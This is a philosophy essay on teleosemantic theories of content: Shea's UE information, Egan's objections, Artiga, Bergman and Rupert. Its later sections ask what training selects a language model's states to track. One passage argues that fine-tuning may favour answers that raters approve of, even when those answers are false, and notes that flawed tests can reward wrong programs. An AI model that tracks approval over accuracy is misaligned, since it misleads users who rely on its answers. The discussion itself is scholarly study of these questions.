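Millikan and Neander could agree about every fact in the frog's history and still disagree about content, because they want it to do different things. Millikan wants content to make sense of behaviour, as food does for the frog's snapping, while Neander wants it to match what the animal can tell apart. Paul Pietroski's imaginary "kimu" show how different the resulting contents can be. The kimu climb a hill to look at red sunsets, which happens to keep them away from their predators. If the habit survived because it kept them away from predators, Millikan's approach implies that the state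 behind it represents the absence of predators, even though only red light triggers that state.

### Shea's theory, step by step

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, asks how content helps scientists explain behaviour, rather than relying on intuitions, which he thinks carry little weight for states as simple as the frog's. A rat gets back to its food because it correctly represents where it is, and gets lost when it represents this wrongly. A good theory should assign contents that can explain success and failure in this way.

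Some mechanisms don't need such an explanation. When someone pulls a rifle's trigger, the firing pin moves, the primer ignites, the propellant explodes and the bullet leaves the barrel. Saying that the moving pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger adds nothing to this list of causes. Shea thinks content becomes useful when a system reliably achieves results in its wider surroundings under varied circumstances.

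He first defines the results that content should help to explain, which he calls task functions. An output is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

1. The system produces it robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and across a range of outside conditions.
2. Natural selection, learning from feedback or the output's contribution to keeping the organism alive has stabilised it, or else someone designed the system to produce it.

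Shea then mostly sets design aside, because a designer's intentions, like those of the teacher in Dretske's theory, already have content.

When a monkey reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to explain why the behaviour persists, but only getting the grape does so directly, so that is the function. Learning can also produce functions much more specific than any that evolution provides. If people win points for touching a small area of a screen, touching that area becomes one of their task functions, although evolution never favoured it. Learning is also the obvious source of functions in a trained network. A behaviour's functions depend on which outcomes have stabilised it, not on which would do so in future, because a future benefit can't explain why the behaviour occurs now, and too many outcomes could turn out to be useful in some circumstances.

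The next step in Shea's theory is correlational information, which a state carries about a condition if the state's occurrence changes the probability of that condition. This requirement is about as weak as the probability-raising theory's, and the psychologist Randy Gallistel criticised Shea for not using a stronger one. In his replies to reviewers of the book, Shea says he doesn't need one, because the other parts of his theory narrow down the candidates.

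The main part is UE information, short for "unmediated explanatory information". A component of a system carries UE information about a condition if:

- the component carries correlational information about the condition, and the system can exploit it;
- the component takes part in an algorithm, meaning a series of internal operations through which the system performs its task functions;
- the correlation plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs them.

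If a component carries UE information about a condition, it represents that condition.

The "unmediated" clause rules out most of the rival correlations. A correlation's role is mediated if the explanation works only when we add a further correlation. For example, the frog's state correlates with little black things, and this helps to explain why frogs survive, but only because little black things tend to be nutritious. If we cite the correlation with nutritious flying objects instead, we don't need to add a further correlation.

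### A rat, a dot and a moving object

Shea's replies apply the clause to one of the book's main case studies, a rat finding its way through a maze. Rats have "place cells", which are brain cells that become active when the animal is in a particular place. Suppose that a rat at location L sees where some food is, works out a route and sets off. It has found food by doing this before, and that feedback reinforced both the calculation and the behaviour. One of its place cells was active each time. The cell's activity correlates with at least three conditions:

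- the rat is at L;
- the rat is somewhere with a little black dot on the floor;
- the rat is somewhere from which certain visible features appear at certain angles to each other.

Setting off in that direction led to food because the rat was at L. The dot was not a cause of the rat's success. We could mention it in an explanation, but we would have to add that the dot makes it likely that the rat is at L. The same is true of the visible features. So the cell represents that the rat is at L.

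The rat may well use the visible features to recognise where it is, and on Neander's approach that would be a reason to count them as the content. Shea instead identifies the content by finding which conditions caused the behaviour to become stable, regardless of how the cell came to correlate with them. He deals with distality in the same way, because the nearer links in the causal chain usually matter to success only through what they indicate about the farther ones.

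Many internal states affect behaviour only through other states, so Shea needs a rule for them too. In another case study, an organism learns to reach towards a moving object. A late state in its visual system correlates with the object's direction of motion, and reaching brought rewards because the object was moving in that direction. The visual system computes this late state from earlier ones that correlate with surface colours or with motion in small regions of the scene. Colour and local motion don't explain the rewards, but they explain why the late state correlates with the object's direction.

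To find the contents of the earlier states, we look for a set of conditions, one for each state, that together make that direction of motion more probable. They must do so in a way that matches how the earlier states together produce the late one. This requirement is demanding because the contents have to fit the computation as a group, and contents that are each plausible separately may not.

For the frog, Shea's theory gives an answer closer to Millikan's than to Neander's, because being black doesn't help a fly nourish a frog. Shea compares this to a set of scales, which tip because of an object's mass and not its volume, even though larger objects are often heavier. He adds that the philosophers' frog is unusually simple. Animals normally use such an early visual signal for several purposes, which would favour a content like "little black thing".

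| Theory | What fixes the content | What the frog's state represents | Is it in error about a pellet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | What the system using the state needs | Food | Yes |
| Neander | What the state has the function of being caused by | A small, dark, moving thing | No |
| Shea | The correlation that directly explains success | A fly, or a flying nutritious object | Yes |

Shea therefore claims to derive correctness conditions from causes, correlations and history, for states much simpler than beliefs. The place cell's activity is correct if the rat is at L. If the rat is somewhere else, the error explains why the rat runs the wrong way.

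Correctness can also come in degrees. Suppose an animal has an internal state that occurs when objects move across the centre of its visual field. While the animal was learning, the objects' speeds averaged 100 degrees per second, with a standard deviation of 10. If its behaviour succeeded because the speeds were distributed this way, the state may represent the whole distribution. If the average later falls to 95 and the standard deviation rises to 15, the mismatch should help to explain how often the animal now makes mistakes, or how large they are.

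### How much determinacy Shea wants

Shea does not think every state must have exactly one content. In his book, he narrows the candidates partly by using the "unmediated" clause and partly by considering how specific a system's task functions are. He also prefers natural properties to artificial combinations, and points out that different vehicles can have different contents. These constraints exclude many candidates, but not all. In his replies, he concedes that it may be unclear whether the frog survives because it catches something in the biological category "fly" or something in the ecological category "flying nutritious object".

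This is a fairly small concession by his own standard, which is that contents should explain success and failure. In the frog's normal surroundings, these two contents would explain nearly the same cases. They would differ if the frog caught a fly with no nutritional value, or a nutritious flying insect that wasn't a fly, but nobody studying frogs is likely to need to know whether the frog's state would then be in error. Bergman counts Shea among the philosophers who have suggested that some indeterminacy of this kind is real.

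The concession may need to be larger, though. Artiga points out that an animal's prey must also be small enough to catch and not poisonous, and that these properties are causes of the animal's success too. The scales comparison explains why "black" is not part of the frog's content, but it doesn't help to exclude "small" and "non-poisonous", which are more like mass than volume.

### Egan's two objections

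Frances Egan thinks the "unmediated" clause brings in the theorist's preferences. In *Content is pragmatic* (2020), Egan accepts that all the correlations are objective, but says there are too many of them. Flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all cause the frog's state. In the frog's normal surroundings these go together, so the frog exploits its state's correlation with one as much as with the others. An explanation that cites nutritious objects is simpler and clearer, because we have already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. Egan objects that this preference for clear explanations is a fact about us, not about the frog.

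Shea replies that the causes of stabilisation fix the content. An explanation that mentions only those causes may also be clearer, but he doesn't choose contents for their clarity. He compares this to the length of a text, which depends on the number of words, even though longer texts tend to be harder to explain.

I think the reply answers part of the objection. Egan's three statements are about what makes the state occur, whereas Shea's test is about what made the behaviour persist. A frog's meal nourishes the frog because of what the meal contains, not because of the meal's colour, and that is true whatever anyone wants to explain.

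But Neander can accept all of Shea's causal facts, including what made the frog's behaviour persist, and still say that a state represents what it has the function of responding to. Shea disagrees because he wants content to explain success and failure. This is a good reason, and the resulting contents don't vary from one observer to another. But it is a reason for choosing a theory, so a weaker version of Egan's point still holds. The causal facts determine a content only once we have decided what contents are supposed to explain.

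Egan also objects that content adds nothing to the explanation. Shea argues that it captures patterns that a list of internal causes would miss. A rat might reach the same food from many starting points and by many routes, and if we listed only the causes inside the rat, we would have to treat each journey separately. Egan agrees that we need to mention the wider pattern, but she thinks we can do so by saying that an internal state correlates with a place, without also saying that it represents the place. For her, talk of content is a "gloss", a convenient shorthand for some of these correlations.

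In the book, Shea responds that this concession is all he needs. If his combination of correlation, computation and history is real and explains behaviour, then the properties he calls contents exist, and only the name is in dispute. He adds in his replies that the history of stabilisation can explain why some of the outcomes an animal reliably produces count as successes, which correlations alone can't do. But Egan could also cite that history without using the word "represents", so the dispute does seem to be largely about whether the combination deserves the name.

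Her first objection matters more in practice. If content is only a gloss, two researchers with different interests could assign different contents to the same state, and nothing about the state would make either of them wrong.

### Artiga's extra rule

Artiga accepts Millikan's focus on the consumer and adds a rule for the vertical problem. His example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that respond to small moving targets and steer it towards them. It catches its prey in about 95% of attempts. Suppose it eats only mosquitoes. Being a mosquito, being small, being able to fly and being nutritious all help explain why these neurons have been useful. Artiga proposes that the neurons represent whichever of these properties best explains why all of them occur together.

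Artiga compares this to a disease. Cystic fibrosis explains why a patient has both inflamed lungs and fertility problems, but neither symptom explains the other or the disease. Similarly, being a mosquito explains why the dragonfly's target is small, has wings and is nutritious, but being small doesn't explain why it has wings. Artiga's rule therefore implies that the neurons represent mosquitoes. Honeybees collect water to cool their hives, and the rule implies that the state guiding them represents water, because being water explains why what they collect is liquid, evaporates and cools things. Biologists also describe the bees as collecting water.

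Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being a mosquito does not explain why an aphid is nutritious, so no single property best explains why all these insects are nutritious. Artiga accepts that the content is then something like "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", and suggests that "bug" is a reasonable approximation.

He also considers the worry that his rule is arbitrary. He answers that most theories of content already rely on explanatory relations, that the chosen property makes sense of an animal's behaviour, and that the results agree with common sense and scientific practice. But he admits there is no consensus about the right contents in these cases, so agreement with common sense is weak support.

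Behaviour can also succeed when the state guiding it counts as false. A dragonfly whose ancestors ate only mosquitoes might catch its first aphid and digest it perfectly well. According to Artiga's rule its state was false, but interpreting the state as "nutritious thing" would have predicted the outcome better. Shea's theory faces the same difficulty if the frog's state represents flies rather than flying nutritious objects.

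### Bergman's case for accepting several contents

Bergman (2021) thinks philosophers should stop trying to eliminate this kind of indeterminacy, which he compares to vagueness. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but the word "bald" is still useful because it clearly does not apply to someone with a full head of hair. Similarly, the frog's state might mean "small, dark, moving thing", "fly" or "food", but it certainly doesn't mean "distant helicopter". A talking frog could still act on a sentence with this kind of indeterminacy.

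Bergman's positive argument starts from the fact that experts disagree even about what a correct theory should predict. Some find it obvious that the frog's state is about food, others that it is about what the frog can distinguish. Bergman thinks the best explanation is that both groups are right about different properties of the state. Each candidate content corresponds to a real norm that comes from evolution, and we don't have to call one of them "the" content.

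Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, develops this idea but drops the comparison with vagueness. He argues that the frog's state fully meets the conditions for having each of several contents, whereas it is unclear whether a vague word meets the conditions for any particular precise meaning. He says the state is subject to a "mosaic" of norms: "small, dark, moving thing" better describes what the state indicates, and "insect" makes better sense of what the frog does. Borrowing from Egan, he says scientists usually mention only one content because they choose whichever suits their current purpose. Unlike Egan, he thinks all the contents are real.

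This view of frogs is attractive, but it has a drawback when only some of a state's contents fit the situation. When a pellet flies past, the frog's state is correct as a representation of a small, dark, moving thing and incorrect as a representation of an insect. Bergman accepts this, and concludes that a state can be more or less correct, and correct in some respects but not others. Since philosophers usually treat truth as all or nothing, he suggests that correctness for such states may not be the same as truth. His solution therefore preserves a kind of error but gives up the idea that each state is simply true or false. He also leaves open whether to accept implausible contents that his version of the theory allows, such as "there is a certain image on the retina".

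Bergman doesn't think people's beliefs are indeterminate in this way. In the 2021 paper, he argues that learning and inference rule out the extra candidates. Suppose a frog learns to ignore small, dark things that follow the pop of a BB gun. If its state meant "small, dark, moving thing", the frog would now be failing to represent many such things, although it has become better at finding food. It seems more natural to say that the state was about flies or food all along. Bergman notes a rival interpretation, on which the state's content changes as the frog learns. A belief also affects many different actions, so its content can't be the condition that makes any one of them succeed. The only condition all its uses share may be that the belief is true.

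He calls this argument "somewhat impressionistic", and in 2024 he says he had overlooked a difficulty that Martínez raised. People can have beliefs about places and events that they could never act on, such as the belief that there was food in the Pinatubo volcano when it erupted. A history of successful action does not obviously settle how to extend a rule to such cases. Bergman is optimistic that it can settle this, but leaves the defence for another occasion.

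### Rupert on content without success

Robert Rupert, whose "best test" theory the previous section described, questions the link between content and success. In his 2021 review of Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, he argues that cognitive scientists don't primarily try to explain success. They look for patterns in behaviour that chance would not produce, then model the processes behind them. People may regard some of these outcomes as good or bad, but that judgement plays no essential part in the model. Similarly, meteorologists can explain hurricanes without explaining why they are bad.

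He lists many kinds of behaviour that don't seem to count as successes or failures. Someone might throw a broken can-opener across the room in frustration, or refuse to eat fudge because it is shaped like faeces. People who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name furniture. Psychologists would explain such behaviour using representations, but it is hard to say what would make it succeed or fail.

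One possible defence, that even strange behaviour can succeed relative to a person's goals, takes the contents of those goals for granted. Shea could appeal to biological needs instead, but Rupert sees no straightforward way to connect the need for food and shelter to the doodles on his own notebook, or to the refusal of food by people with eating disorders.

Another defence is that parts of the brain compute definite mathematical functions, so their outputs can be correct or incorrect whatever the person does. Rupert thinks this may work for narrow tasks in early vision, but doubts that it will work for more complex thought, in which many sloppy and overlapping processes together produce behaviour.

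A third possibility is that states get their contents from successful behaviour and keep them when they are involved in behaviour that is neither successful nor unsuccessful. Rupert objects that the system may process the states too differently in the two kinds of case for them to count as the same type, since Shea counts two states as the same type only if the system processes them in the same way.

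Rupert would prefer to treat evolutionary history, learning and the strength of past correlations as variables in a statistical model. For example, researchers could ask how much of the variation in whether someone greets Pat depends on how strongly Pat's presence has correlated with a certain internal state in the past. This might show which relations matter for behaviour, and by how much, but it wouldn't settle when the state is mistaken. If two correlations each account for part of the behaviour, the model gives each a weight, and we still need a reason to treat one of them as the standard of correctness. Rupert allows that the stabilisation of robust behaviour could ground content in roughly the way Shea describes, even if we don't regard that behaviour as successful. This would keep much of Shea's theory but require another account of error.

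### The limits of the theory

Shea restricts his theory to representations whose content does not depend on consciousness, on whether they justify a person's beliefs, on their role in giving reasons to other people, or on a structure like that of sentences. He calls these representations "subpersonal". The theory therefore does not cover ordinary conscious beliefs and desires. Rupert finds this limit unmotivated, since cognitive scientists should also want to model how people explain their beliefs to each other. Shea says that he is not assuming any deep division in the mind, and that "subpersonal" is just a label for cases without these complications.

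Shea opens the book with a remark by the philosopher Martin Davies, who thought that "huffing and puffing with correlation and function" might explain the content of states below the level of belief but was unlikely to explain the content of beliefs. He shares Davies's optimism about the simpler states, and hopes that explaining them will be a step towards explaining the rest.

The exclusion of sentence-like structure matters for compositionality, the way the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Shea's theory does allow some structure. Place cells that are active together correspond to places that are close together, and the rat uses this correspondence to plan routes. So a relation between cells can represent a relation between places, much as distances on a map represent distances on the ground. But this is different from combining a name with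 a predicate to say something about a particular object. Shea sets aside representations available only to those who can use genuine singular terms, such as names, so we need a further account of how the parts of such a thought refer.

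## What training selects a language model's states to track

If a language model's internal states have functions, those functions presumably come from training, since the model does not eat or reproduce. The feedback in training comes mostly from text and from people's ratings of the model's answers, not from the cities and animals the text describes, so it is hard to say what the model's states have the function of tracking.

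### How training keeps a state

In pretraining, the algorithm gives the model a stretch of text and compares the model's prediction with the token that comes next. The error, called the loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. For example, if the text says "The capital of France is Paris", the loss on "Paris" is 1.61 if the model gave it a probability of 0.2, and 0.69 if the model gave it 0.5.

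The algorithm then works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is gradient descent. Take a connection that runs from an internal state R straight to the model's score for "Paris". At each point in the text, its weight changes by

η × (*y* − *p*) × *a*,

where *a* is how active R is, *p* is now the probability the model gives to "Paris", *y* is 1 if "Paris" comes next and 0 if it doesn't, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If R is active and "Paris" comes next, the connection gets stronger. If R is active and some other token comes next, it gets weaker. When R is either on or off, these changes balance out once the model's average probability for "Paris" on the occasions when R is on matches how often "Paris" follows. Weights in earlier layers change in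 response to a similar signal, which the algorithm passes back through the layers in between.

A state that helps the model predict text is likely to last, because the training algorithm strengthens the connections that produce and use it. Other states may last simply because they make no difference to the loss. Like the thumping of the heart, these states persist for reasons other than their effects.

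Natural selection needs a population of rivals that leave different numbers of offspring, whereas gradient descent usually adjusts a single model. It calculates which small changes would improve the model, without building the alternatives and letting them compete. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, make the most developed case that training can give a model's states content, but even they find it less clear that training involves the relevant kind of selection than that it resembles learning. They suggest that training involves selection at least as much as making other artefacts does, since designers make many choices along the way.

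The difference probably doesn't matter to the theories in the previous section. An etiological function requires only that a thing's past effects explain why it is still there, and in the formula above, R's past activity and the tokens that followed it changed the weight. A rat can learn a route without a population of rival rats, and Shea still counts the outcome as a function. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, grants that training is genuine selection, but asks "selection against what?" and denies that it connects a language model's states to the world.

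### Four things a state might track

People observe the world, form beliefs about it, and write some of those beliefs down. The model trains on what they write, and then on other people's ratings of its answers.

Suppose training has kept a state that is active for most true statements and inactive for most false ones. The state will also correlate with what texts say, what people believe and what raters like. Its function could be to track any of these, and what counts as an error would depend on which one it tracks. The last column of the table is about a myth that most people believe, most texts repeat and raters reward.

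| What the state has the function of tracking | It is in error if it is active and | Is it in error about the myth? |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The statement is false | Yes |
| Patterns in text | Texts do not usually continue that way | No |
| Human beliefs | People do not believe the statement | No |
| Raters' approval | Raters would not reward the statement | No |

The lower three candidates, beliefs, texts and ratings, differ from one another in other cases. Novels contain many sentences that nobody believes, and a rater may reward an elegant answer that she suspects is wrong. But all three imply that a state that responds to the myth is working properly. This is mostly a distality problem, because beliefs, texts and ratings all lie on the causal chain between the world and the model's weights.

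### Coelho Mollo and Millière's case for the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some states of language models refer to things in the world. They set two conditions, which they take from the theories of Millikan, Neander and Shea:

1. The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect causal chain.
2. The state has a history of selection that has given it the function of carrying this information.

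They think the first condition is easy to meet. People who live in the world write the text, so it reflects the world. Stories, for example, tend to describe events in the order they happened. The model is connected to the world indirectly, but so are many human thoughts. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's state may have acquired its content with the help of other thinkers and still have that content whether or not anyone interprets it. On their view, a sceptic who concludes that the states only borrow their meaning from people would be confusing how a state got its content with whether that content depends on interpretation.

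The second condition is harder, because predicting the next token is a task about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the model's "proximate" function and distinguish it from "ultimate" functions, such as describing the world accurately, which the model achieves by predicting tokens. In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, first published in 2021, Patrick Butlin argued that a system that performs only linguistic tasks can't represent concrete objects, but that a chatbot may also perform tasks that concern the non-linguistic world.

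Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, defend the more optimistic hypothesis that a language model's activations refer to objects and have truth conditions. They also reject the objection that a model can't represent the world if its developers trained it only to predict the next word. Natural selection favours only survival and reproduction, but it produced frogs with states that track flies, because tracking flies helps a frog survive. So a narrow training goal doesn't rule out states with richer functions. The comparison with evolution is limited, though, because the frog benefits from the fly itself, whereas a model that predicts "Paris" benefits only from the appearance of the token.

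### What pretraining selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière think pretraining can select for states that track more than text. People can express any one fact in a huge number of sentences. A model could memorise each sentence separately, but it needs far fewer weights to keep track of the fact and use it to predict them all. They also cite a mathematical result by Delétang and colleagues (2024) that minimising the loss in next-token prediction is equivalent to compressing the text as efficiently as possible. They argue that when a structured domain generates the text, the best compression follows that structure.

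Their main example is a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, and whose internal states turned out to track the board position. They make this argument more tentatively than their argument about fine-tuning, and expect it to apply only in limited domains. A board game has fixed pieces and strict rules, unlike ordinary text, which is messy and open-ended.

Games are also special because, in a transcript of legal moves, the position on the board determines which moves can come next, whatever the players believe. In ordinary text, facts influence what people write through what they believe. If nine out of ten writers accept a myth, a model will usually predict their writing better by tracking their beliefs than by tracking the truth. The compression argument therefore favours tracking whatever best explains what people write, which often includes facts about the world,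 but also mistakes, jokes and habits of speech.

Shea's "unmediated" clause, which ruled out the dot on the floor as the content of a rat's place cell, supports the same conclusion. A pretrained model succeeds when it predicts the right token. The fact that Paris is the capital of France explains this success only if we add that people tend to write what is true. The same reasoning therefore implies that the content of the model's state should concern the text, or perhaps the writers, rather than France.

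*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, similarly argues that a pretrained model's states represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning facts about which words appear together. This is plausible for a state that responds to a single phrase, but less obvious for one that responds equally to "Paris", "the French capital" and a description of the city that uses neither phrase. The simplest account of what these expressions have in common is that they are about Paris. A sceptic could instead say that people use them in similar contexts. The training loss alone wouldn't refute this, because a state with either content would improve the model's predictions by the same amount.

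Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a pretrained model may acquire new functions while it processes a prompt. Given a few worked examples, a model can often continue the pattern, and some researchers think it does so through something like learning in its activations. If the examples set a task about the world, the states that help the model perform it might acquire a function that concerns the world.

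One of their examples is an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), which Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes in more detail. The experimenters gave a model 60 examples of numerical colour codes paired with colour names, then asked it to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the codes and names had been paired at random. The model scored 36% on a "rotated" version, in which every pairing was different but the relations between the colours stayed the same.

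The rotated result is good evidence that the model had not simply memorised the pairings, as Yetman argues, but weaker evidence that its states have the function of tracking something in the world. The model did just as well when the names no longer matched the codes' real colours, so success in this task meant fitting the examples in the prompt. The model may have relied on real relations between colours, which the rotation preserved, but the experimenters decided which answers were correct.

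### Alien contents

All four candidates are conditions that people already have words for. In a 2026 post on the philosophy site *The Brains Blog* about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a language model's states have contents that match no human concept. The histories, pressures and standards of success that shape a model are very unlike an animal's, so its states might track categories that help with prediction or reward but that nobody has named. A state that looks like a "truth" state might track something like "the kind of claim that a careful editor would leave in".

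They also think that the best theory of content for neural networks may differ substantially from the theories that philosophers developed for animals. They want any such theory to separate content from mere correlation, explain error, identify the vehicles of content and help researchers predict the effects of interventions. An alien content would make those effects harder to predict. A researcher who labelled the state "true" would predict its behaviour well except on true claims that the careful editor would have cut.

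### What fine-tuning selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière's most direct argument is that fine-tuning gives some of a language model's states the function of carrying information about the world. In the best-known method, human raters choose the better of two answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Raters typically look for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty or factual accuracy. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is, so they argue that fine-tuning strengthens states because they carry information about the world, and that this gives the states their function.

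The argument does not require the model to be very accurate, because a state can have a function and fail to perform it. But it applies only to states that fine-tuning for accuracy has reinforced. Developers usually limit how far fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, so many states may remain only because pretraining produced them.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should determine whether a model's states have content, when pretraining is what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a system's performance is a separate matter from whether its states have content. Some very simple organisms have contentful states, and a complicated system might produce impressive results without any. This seems right, because a small change in training could introduce a new standard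 of success even if it barely improved the model.

It is less clear that the new standard is accuracy. Suppose raters compare a true answer with a false one for each of 1,000 factual questions.

- On 850 questions, they know the true answer and prefer it.
- On 100, they believe the false answer and prefer it.
- On 50, they know the true answer but prefer the false one because it is better written.

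A model that always gave the true answer would match the raters' preferences 850 times. One that always gave the answer the raters believe would match them 950 times, and one that always gave the answer they approve of would match them every time. If the three were equally easy to learn, training would favour the last. The truth might be simpler for a model to track than the raters' quirks, but the feedback would still reward the approved answer whenever it differed from the true one.

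*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's states towards human beliefs, which reach the model through texts and people's judgements of its answers. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that language models have access to truths only through the people who supply the text and the feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths. But in the last 50 cases of the invented ratings, the raters reward something they don't believe, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't necessarily direct the states towards human beliefs either.

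A chatbot's function seems to be getting approval, by the same rule under which the function of Shea's monkey is getting the grape rather than moving its arm. Accurate answers explain why the chatbot's behaviour persists only because raters tend to approve of them.

This reasoning may prove too much. The monkey learns through a reward signal in its own brain, which is a more direct cause of the learning than the grape. If the most direct cause always determined the function, the monkey's function would be to produce that signal. A natural reply is that evolution shaped the monkey's reward system to respond to food, and would have eliminated a system that responded to something useless. Similarly, developers employ raters because their approval is a fair guide to accuracy, and can replace them or change their instructions when it is not.

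*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post by the AI researcher Abram Demski, describes a longer chain of this kind, in which evolution optimised people, people optimised gradient descent, and gradient descent optimised the language model. Demski sees no need to build the chain into a theory of meaning, but a defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière could use it to explain why the function is accuracy and not approval. This defence would rely on developers' intentions, which Shea set aside because he wanted to explain content from scratch. That reason is weaker here, since one can explain a machine's content while taking human content for granted.

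Developers also train models without raters, by rewarding them for solving problems that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. Here, a rater's false belief can't cause a wrong answer to be rewarded, though a badly written test can. This makes a stronger case that the model's states have a function beyond winning human approval, but the case mostly covers states that track things like programs and calculations, not states about Paris.

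### Second-hand contact with the world

Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics gets its credibility from animal cases. A frog is in contact with flies, its own survival sets the standard of success, and the benefit is food. He says language models lack these direct ties to the world. A model's contact is with text, its standard of success comes from raters who have their own contact with the world, and the benefit is more acceptable language. He thinks teleosemantics always required the world a state represents to be the same as the world that selects for it, and that nobody noticed because in animals they always are.

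Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. "Outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum, and the settlers' language changes as they get used to this. The model still suggests stepping outside for some fresh air, and will keep doing so until someone trains it on text from Mars. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states track texts about a world rather than the world itself.

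The example does not decide between two accounts of what the model's states represent. A teleosemanticist can accept all of it. The model's advice is mistaken, and calling it mistaken already treats it as being about conditions outside. States often keep their old functions in new surroundings, which is why a frog among pellets makes mistakes. A person who had just arrived on Mars might make the same mistake as the model. Someone who thinks the model's states represent patterns in text can instead say that they still represent text from Earth correctly.

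His point about borrowed standards is harder to answer. A frog that mistakes pellets for flies goes hungry, but training doesn't penalize a model for sharing its raters' mistake. Testimony can also mislead people, but they can usually check some of what they hear by acting on it. Pretraining and training on ratings don't give the model that opportunity.

Adding a camera or a body doesn't automatically help. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Its training rewarded the matching and nothing else, so they doubt that its states refer to what the pictures show. They also discuss SayCan, a robot in which a language model breaks instructions into steps. Its designers did not train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the body adds nothing to what the language model's states refer to. In their 2026 post they point to newer systems,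 such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and physical actions. Some of these systems' states last because they help the robot change its surroundings, which brings the selecting world and the represented world back together. (Cojocariu would still not be satisfied. He thinks reference begins with an organism's own felt encounters with things, which training on batches of data does not provide.)

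### Does selection presuppose representation?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how a physical system comes to have any representations. In Wu's demanding sense of the word, a representation stands for something, the system uses it in a way that is sensitive to what it is about, and it can be wrong by a standard that belongs to the system's own organisation and not just to an observer. Neural networks clearly have what Wu calls statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data, but it is an open question whether any of these are also representations in the demanding sense.

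Wu argues that teleosemantics can't answer this question because the theory assumes what it is supposed to explain. On the theory, a state has content only if the rest of the system uses it as a guide, and Wu says that a system that uses states as guides is already organised as a representer. The appeal to selection is not the problem, since selection itself requires no representations.

For a language model, the worry is about what it means for later layers to "use" the information in a state. If it means only that they compute something from the state and that the result lowers the loss, this doesn't assume any representation, and gradient descent can explain how the arrangement arose. Shea could describe use in this way. Wu would presumably reply that this is only a statistical encoding. But then they disagree about whether representation requires more than an exploited correlation with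 the right history, and Wu defines the more demanding notion without showing that claims about models depend on it. Wu also says that, if a state has content, teleosemantics may be fine as an account of which content it has. So the argument doesn't help us choose among the four candidates, but it is a reason to doubt that a state must have any of them just because training kept it.

### Identical weights, different histories

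If content depends on history, two models could have identical weights yet differ in what their states represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this. They imagine a "Swamp LLM", a network whose developers set its starting weights at random and by luck get exactly the weights of a fully trained model. (The name comes from Swampman, a philosopher's imaginary duplicate of a person, created by lightning in a swamp.) The two networks would give the same answers to every question. But they say the Swamp LLM's states represent nothing, because no selection process has given them functions, so nothing makes some of its outputs successes and others failures.

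In a variant of the case, a model is only pretrained but happens to end up with the same weights as a model that was also fine-tuned. The first model's states have whatever contents pretraining can provide, but lack those that the second model's states got from fine-tuning.

These verdicts are consistent, but they are awkward for anyone who wants to find out what a model represents by looking inside it. Every activation, probe score and steering result would be the same for the trained model and the lucky one, so a researcher would have to consult the training records to learn whether a state misrepresents anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that even brief fine-tuning would start to establish functions. The lucky model could therefore acquire content with hardly any change to its weights, since they would already be good.

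The Swamp LLM is hypothetical, but the etiological view has a milder implication for real models. If two developers produced similar internal states, one using raters who cared about accuracy and the other using raters who cared about charm, the view implies that those states could differ in content.

### Functions from deployment

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes to drop history. AI systems are artefacts, and an artefact's function usually depends on what people want it for. The proposal has two steps:

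1. A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
2. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. If a state inside the chatbot helps it answer by carrying information about some condition, the state has the function of carrying that information and misrepresents when it fails to do so.

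One objection is that nobody intends a state to do anything in particular if they don't know it exists. The abstract attributes a version of this objection to Hurshman (2024) and answers it with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans wanted durable concrete but knew nothing about these plates. The abstract argues that the minerals still had the function of forming them, because that is how they contributed to durability.

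The main argument for the proposal is that interpretability researchers usually want to know how a model does the job people currently give it and where it will fail, while the training history may have stabilised a different role. This argument has some merit, but the history is still useful evidence. A researcher who knows that raters rewarded confident answers has a reason to look for failures in confident answers, even if she thinks present use fixes the content of the model's states.

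The table compares the two views on models with identical weights.

| Model and use | Etiological view | Deployment view |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and fine-tuned, answers factual questions | Contents from both stages of training | Contents from answering questions |
| Lucky twin with pretraining only, answers factual questions | Contents from pretraining only | Same as the first model |
| Lucky twin with no training, answers factual questions | No contents | Same as the first model |
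| Lucky twin with no training and no use | No contents | No contents |

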